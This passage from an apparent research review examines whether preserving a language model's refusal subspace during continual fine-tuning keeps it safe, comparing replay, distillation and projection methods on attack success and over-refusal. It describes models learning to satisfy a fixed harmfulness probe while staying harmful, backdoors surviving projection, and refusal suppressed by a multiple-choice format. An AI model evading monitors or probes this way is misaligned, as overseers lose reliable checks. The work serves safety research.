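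| Method | ASR, clean data | ASR, poisoned data | Math accuracy, clean data | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% | 1.3% |
| EWC | 44.8% | – | 23.8% | – |
| MagMax | 16.0% | – | 22.8% | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% | – |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% | 14.4% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | – | 22.0% | – |

On clean data, projection with A-GEM worked about as well as replay with DER. On poisoned data, DER was much better, with an attack success rate of only 4.8% when 30% of the data was harmful. A-GEM blocks only the part of a step that opposes one average direction, so harmful examples can still teach compliance through other directions, and A-GEM doesn't correct the drift afterwards. DER's penalty grows as the outputs drift, which pulls the model back. However, DER models refused harmless requests about eleven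 times as often as models trained with ordinary LoRA.

LwF seems to keep harm low with little over-refusal, but those figures need checking. Its ASR is identical on clean and poisoned data for all three tasks that Alssum and colleagues tried, yet it rises to 55.6% on math when a fifth of the data is harmful. An error in one of the tables seems more likely than three exact matches by coincidence. EWC's weak result fits earlier evidence that protecting individual weights works poorly.

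The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they tested different methods. SafeAnchor protects about eight directions per layer, while A-GEM uses one for the whole model. The replay baseline in the SafeAnchor experiments trained the model on safe answers, while DER trains it to reproduce the aligned model's output scores. Neither study compared SafeAnchor with DER, so it's unclear whether projection would add much to a good replay method. Another option is to filter the data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses gradients to choose training examples, on the grounds that harmless content can still cause destructive updates.

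### How quickly does a subspace go out of date?

Guo, Wu and Yiu measured how far their safety subspace turned as Llama-2 was trained on medicine, law and programming in sequence. The average cosine between the subspace's directions before and after training was 0.91 for medicine, 0.89 for law and 0.87 for programming. Across all three domains it was 0.82, an angle of about 35 degrees, while random subspaces would have a cosine of about 0.006. Keeping the original subspace throughout, instead of updating it, lowered the final safety score by 5.1 points, but the score was still far above that of every competing method.

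This is some of the most direct evidence on whether sensitive directions turn during training, the question that Springer and colleagues' theory raises. LoRA itself may cause part of the turn. Its matrix B normally starts at zero, and until B changes, changing the matrix A has no effect on the output. A Fisher matrix computed at that point therefore contains only directions in B, and directions in A appear once training has begun.

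A subspace can also go out of date within a single training run. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* addresses the reverse problem of protecting general ability while a model learns to be safer. Its method, OGPSA, computes one protected direction from examples of helpful answers and another from examples of truthful answers, and recomputes both every few training steps.

In Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary safety training by direct preference optimization lowered accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 3.3% to 1.6%. OGPSA kept accuracy at 3.4% when it refreshed the subspace every five steps, but with a fixed subspace accuracy fell to 1.5%, no better than ordinary training. Refreshing did not help on MMLU, where the score was highest, at 74.9%, with the fixed subspace. OGPSA's directions may become outdated sooner than SafeAnchor's because they come from small batches, while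 SafeAnchor averages over 500 examples.

The choice of reference data mattered as well. When OGPSA protected only the direction for helpful answers, SimpleQA accuracy still fell to 1.9%.

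## Does a preserved subspace guarantee preserved behavior?

Even if a defense keeps the safety subspace in place through every update, the developer still needs to know whether that is sufficient to keep the model's behavior unchanged. A separate question is whether it is necessary, meaning whether a model must keep its original subspace to continue refusing harmful requests.

Arditi and colleagues describe their refusal direction as both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but they tested this by removing and adding the direction in models that were already trained. Those tests don't establish that the direction remains necessary and sufficient after the model's weights are updated.

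One counterexample rules out a guarantee, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado report counterexamples for both questions. Their experiment separates two ways of reinforcing a model's refusal behavior.

### Replay and distillation, alone and together

The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B with LoRA on programming, German summarization and science questions, using 5,000 examples per task. In some runs, the model also trained on 500 stored safety examples during each task. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but dangerous-sounding request with a helpful answer. They kept only requests that the starting model already handled well.

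Supervised replay trains the model to write the stored answers. Logit distillation works like DER in Alssum and colleagues' study, holding the model's output scores (logits) on those answers close to the starting model's. The full loss is

L = L_task + β × L_replay + α × (average of (logit now − logit at start)²),

where α and β are each 0 or 1. Setting both to 0 gives ordinary fine-tuning.

The table shows averages over three task orders. The over-refusal test used 500 hard harmless prompts. The last column gives the share of refusals that disappeared when the researchers ablated the model's own refusal direction.

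| Model and training | Cosine with starting direction | ASR | Over-refusal | Refusals removed by ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, starting model | 1.000 | 52.1% | 13.0% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 0.737 | 69.6% | 3.9% | −29% |
| Mistral-7B, replay | 0.718 | 1.0% | 66.4% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B, distillation | 0.976 | 46.7% | 18.1% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B, both | 0.960 | 7.1% | 60.5% | 30% |
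| Llama-3-8B, starting model | 1.000 | 5.8% | 72.4% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary | 0.891 | 38.3% | 11.1% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B, replay | 0.827 | 1.2% | 77.2% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B, distillation | 0.995 | 4.9% | 74.9% | 71% |
| Llama-3-8B, both | 0.992 | 1.4% | 72.3% | 54% |

In Mistral, ordinary fine-tuning and replay each turned the refusal direction by a little over 40 degrees. One left a model that answered most harmful requests, and the other a model that answered almost none. So a model doesn't need its original refusal direction to refuse harmful requests, and the size of the turn doesn't show whether safety improved or got worse. (Two directions that are each 43 degrees from the original can be as much as 86 degrees from each other, so the two kinds of training may have turned it in quite different ways.)

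Taking the new direction's length into account doesn't help much. Multiplying the cosine by this length shows how far apart harmful and harmless prompts still are along the old direction. In Mistral, this separation fell to about 53% of its original value after ordinary fine-tuning and 61% after replay. In Llama, it fell to 78% and 75%, so the replay model kept slightly less of the separation even though it was safer.

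The replay models are safe only in that they give few harmful answers. Mistral refused two thirds of the hard harmless prompts after replay. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless prompts, Llama's over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. No model in the study still refused selectively after its direction had turned a long way, so selective refusal may depend on the original direction more than blanket refusal does.

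Results from Mistral suggest that preserving the refusal direction does not guarantee preserved behavior. With both signals, Mistral's refusal direction kept a cosine of 0.960 with the original, but its attack success rate (ASR) fell from 52.1% to 7.1% and its over-refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 60.5%. Distillation alone gave nearly the same cosine, 0.976, with an ASR of 46.7%. A check of the direction would have passed both models, although the distillation-only model gave more than six times as many harmful answers.

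Most of the refusals added by training seem to depend on something other than the model's refusal direction. On the harmful prompts in the ablation test, the starting Mistral refused 72%, or about 42% with its refusal direction removed. The model trained with both signals refused 94%, or about 66% with its direction removed. Removing the direction therefore lowered the refusal rate by roughly 30 percentage points before training and 28 after.

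Replay changed Llama more thoroughly. Removing the model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6% of its refusals, compared with 69% in the starting model. The change appeared after the first task, when the figure was 3%, and recurred with other random seeds. A purely geometric test would have missed it because the direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that a different direction or layer could now control Llama's refusals, so the result doesn't prove that refusal has spread over many dimensions. The wording of the stored refusals may also matter. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* studies a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and links easily ablated refusals to training examples that open in the same few ways. More varied openings spread the training gradients over more directions and could make refusals harder to remove.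 The replay study did not test whether the stored refusals had this effect on Llama.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran ordinary fine-tuning and the combined method in all six task orders, and the behavioral results were consistent. After ordinary fine-tuning, ASR was always higher than the starting model's, ranging from 57.9% to 76.2% in Mistral and from 19.6% to 52.1% in Llama. After the combined method, it was always lower than the starting model's, averaging 7.4% in Mistral and 1.1% in Llama. Scores on the three tasks were similar with every method, so task accuracy did not reveal the large differences in refusal.

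In two Mistral runs with both signals, storing equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered over-refusal by 11 to 15 points and raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points.

### Why the direction may still be worth tracking

Every fine-tuned model in the table with a cosine above 0.95 had an ASR no higher than the starting model's. A developer might therefore treat a preserved direction as a sign that the model hasn't become less safe, even if it doesn't guarantee the same behavior. Training with distillation alone fits this view best, because it kept both the direction and the behavior close to the starting model's.

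But every model with a high cosine was trained with distillation, which acts on the outputs directly. If training keeps the scores for each word of a refusal fixed, there is little pressure to change the activations that produce those scores. Distillation may therefore have preserved both the direction and the behavior, without either one preserving the other. The penalty experiment by Asif and Amiri is better evidence for a causal role, because it restrained activation edits inside the refusal subspace and did not match outputs. Smaller edits overall could still explain some of the benefit.

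A more basic reply is that one direction at one layer is a narrow test of a subspace. The Mistral direction accounted for only 42% of refusals even before fine-tuning, so we shouldn't expect it to predict the rest. Preserving a larger subspace at every layer might work better. Preserving every activation on every prompt would certainly work, because the model's answers would stay the same, but then the model couldn't learn anything new.

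In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked three directions instead of one. They compared two ways of training the base version of Mistral-7B: ordinary fine-tuning on conversations, and R2D2, which trains a model to refuse a pool of attacks and keeps updating the attacks as the model changes. For each method, they measured drift from an early checkpoint that already refused harmful requests directly.

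| | Largest principal angle at step 500 | ASR, early checkpoint → step 500 | Refusal of harmless prompts, early checkpoint → step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53° | 64.0% → 57.8% | 28.4% → 7.6% |
| R2D2 | 43° | 0% → 25.0% | 100% → 22.8% |

Lan and colleagues conclude that the amount of drift doesn't explain robustness. They base this on the final checkpoints, where the model that drifted more was also less robust, but that result is equally consistent with drift being harmful. The changes within each run support their conclusion better, because ASR fell slightly in the run where the subspace turned further and rose sharply in the run where it turned less. This evidence comes from only one model, with one run per method.

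They also looked for the direction that best controlled refusal without much effect on harmless prompts. During R2D2 training, the best direction's location moved from layer 23 or 24 to the model's first layer. A test fixed at layer 24 would have kept measuring a direction that no longer controlled refusal best.

Preserving a subspace would guarantee safe behavior only if four conditions held. The subspace would have to include everything that refusal depends on, and the later layers would have to keep using it in the same way. The prompts used to find it would have to represent those that users will send, and the starting model would have to be safe. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

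### When the subspace is incomplete

Models refuse for different reasons, and one direction may not cover them all. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of criminal requests, of questions with missing information and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities between 0.4 and 0.6. Each direction came from only 32 prompts per group, so sampling noise probably accounts for some of the difference between directions, but those for similar kinds of refusal clustered together.

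Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. For a developer who cares only about harmful requests, this is mild evidence that the direction doesn't capture all refusal behavior. It matters more to a developer who is concerned about over-refusal, because a test of the safety direction could miss a change in how the model handles other requests.

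Several directions can also control the same kind of refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues found with their cones. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in three models trained with the paper's method. In each model, adding any one of four to six directions to the activations of harmless prompts made the model refuse more than a fifth of those prompts. The researchers had found these directions at different stages of training, and many were still active on harmful prompts in the finished models. An update could therefore damage one direction and leave the others working, or preserve the direction being tested and damage the rest.

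Lu and colleagues describe how an attacker can exploit the same redundancy. Large models have many internal routes to the same output, so harmful fine-tuning can bypass the parts that a defense locks. Removing a subspace can be misleading for a similar reason. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) found that projection can stop a LoRA backdoor from working in ordinary tests without erasing what the adapter learned, so a little further training can bring the behavior back.

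### When later layers or later tokens override the signal

Neither study above includes a model that kept its safety signal but became much less safe. Research on how models recognize harm has better examples.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at two places in the prompt. Activations at the last word of the user's instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, even when the model answered it. Activations at the end of the full prompt, after the template tokens, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

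The researchers then examined models fine-tuned on examples of accepting harmful instructions. These models complied with harmful requests, but their internal representations of harmfulness had hardly changed, so they would have passed a test of the harmfulness direction alone.

Zhao and colleagues used the surviving signal in Qwen2 to build a detector that caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised with persuasive language, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. A preserved subspace may therefore be useful for monitoring even after the model has stopped acting on it.

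The signal can also disappear partway through a response. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from activations and applied it at each token. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the template tokens just before the answer. The drop was larger in deeper layers.

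They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the units that move information between tokens. Ablating some of these heads brought the attack success rate below 10%, so the drop is unlikely to be just a quirk of the probe. A subspace test that measured the signal in the middle of the reasoning would give a reassuring result for a model that is about to comply.

### When the prompts are new

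A model can stop refusing without a weight update. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in both open and multiple-choice form. When the model had to pick a letter, it almost never refused, even on questions it usually refused in open form.

When those usually refused questions were asked in open form, their activations at layer 11 had a cosine of about 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. In multiple-choice form, the cosine was less than 0.04, compared with about 0.03 for harmless prompts. The multiple-choice format didn't activate the direction, but any comparison of weights would have shown perfect preservation because the weights were the same in both cases.

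The researchers also removed the ten attention heads that most favored the answer letters. The probability of a typical refusal opening rose from under 1% to about 5%, while removing random heads from the same layers had little effect. So competition from the letters seems to be one cause, though the model still picked a letter most of the time. The results for Qwen3-8B were weaker.

Null-space projectors have the same limitation, because their exact guarantee covers only recorded inputs and not requests in an unfamiliar format.

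### When the starting model was unsafe

Preserving a model's original behavior also preserves its flaws. Distillation kept Mistral close to its starting behavior, so it still answered 46.7% of harmful requests. Llama likewise still refused about three quarters of the hard harmless prompts after distillation. Two of the three models in Entesari and Fazlyab's comparison of defenses were also poorly aligned from the start.

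A developer with a poorly aligned model wants its behavior to change. In Mistral, replay lowered the attack success rate from the starting model's level far more than distillation did, although it also moved the refusal direction much further. A rule that rejected any update with a low cosine similarity between the old and new refusal directions would have rejected replay and accepted distillation.

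### A test that combines geometry, ablation and behavior

Measurements of geometry, ablation and behavior can each mislead on their own. A fuller test could combine them as follows:

1. Measure the starting model's ASR, over-refusal rate and task accuracy, and decide in advance what levels would be acceptable after the update.
2. Search for the safety subspace at every layer. Choose where to measure it by removing and adding directions, and record what share of refusals each removal eliminates.
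3. After the update, measure activity in the old subspace and search again for a new one.
4. In the updated model, ablate the old subspace, the new one and a control subspace.
5. Test behavior on prompts that played no part in finding the subspace, including new formats and attacks.

The acceptable levels in the first step should be absolute as well as relative, so that an unsafe starting model can't pass by staying the same.

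For the second step, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) provides a useful template. It extracts a direction at each of 28 layers, then checks whether removing that direction stops refusal and adding it causes refusal. A layer qualifies only if both interventions work. The study used 16 validation prompts of each kind, so a measured rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points. A test meant to detect small changes needs many more prompts.

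The new search in the third step matters most when a defense has trained against the old subspace. In *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, researchers took models that did not refuse harmful requests and trained them to satisfy a fixed probe for harmful content. The models learned to shift their activations across the probe's boundary, but their answers stayed largely harmful. When the researchers kept retraining the probe, harmful compliance fell substantially. A defense could likewise satisfy a fixed subspace test without making the model's answers much less harmful.

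The ablation step also has to include a check of what the model writes. When Lan and colleagues removed three directions at an early R2D2 checkpoint, the refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 100% to zero, but every reply in their check of ordinary requests was empty or nonsensical. The drop in refusals is therefore not strong evidence that the directions caused refusal.

At the last checkpoint, removing three directions had the opposite effect, raising refusals of harmless prompts from 22.8% to 96.8%. The model also became much less helpful. Those directions were in the first layer, where an edit affects every later layer, so general disruption may explain part of the result. Lan and colleagues accepted a single direction only if ablating it left the model's output probabilities on safe prompts nearly unchanged. The same rule should apply to whole subspaces.

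The attacks in the final step need to target the updated model. Lan and colleagues' last R2D2 checkpoint had an ASR of 25.0% against attacks prepared on another checkpoint, but 61.3% against GCG attacks prepared on that last checkpoint. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening* found that models trained to resist one family of attacks still had ASRs of 10% or more against others. The researchers also varied the share of harmless training data, but no share they tried gave acceptable results on all three of direct safety, refusal of harmless requests and resistance to other attacks.

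The behavioral test also needs enough prompts to detect a small rise in ASR. To detect a rise from 5% to 8% four times out of five, at the 5% significance level, a developer would need about 1,050 prompts per model if the two sets of results were independent. Giving both models the same prompts can reduce this number. With the 240 prompts that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used, a three-point rise is only about seven more harmful answers, which could easily be chance.

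The measurements can then be read together:

| Old subspace | Ablation in the updated model | Refusal of harmful requests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Works as before | Unchanged | The mechanism is probably intact for the prompts tested |
| Preserved | Works as before | More frequent | Other directions now add refusals |
| Preserved | Few refusals left to remove | Less frequent | Later layers or tokens override the signal |
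| Turned | Works on the new subspace only | Unchanged | The mechanism has moved |
| Turned | Works on neither subspace | Unchanged or more frequent | Refusal depends on other directions or layers |

Mistral with both signals fits the second row. Llama after replay may fit the last row, but Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ablated only the new direction, which they extracted from one layer. The old direction, or a direction from another layer, could still have had some effect.

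Even the full test can't show that preserving the subspace is what preserves the behavior. For that, researchers would need training runs that vary the two separately. One run could hold the subspace fixed and leave the outputs free to change. Another could match the starting model's outputs on a wide range of prompts while a penalty forces the refusal direction to rotate. If refusal survived only the second run, the subspace would be a by-product of the behavior. If it survived only the first, developers would have a much better reason to protect the subspace.
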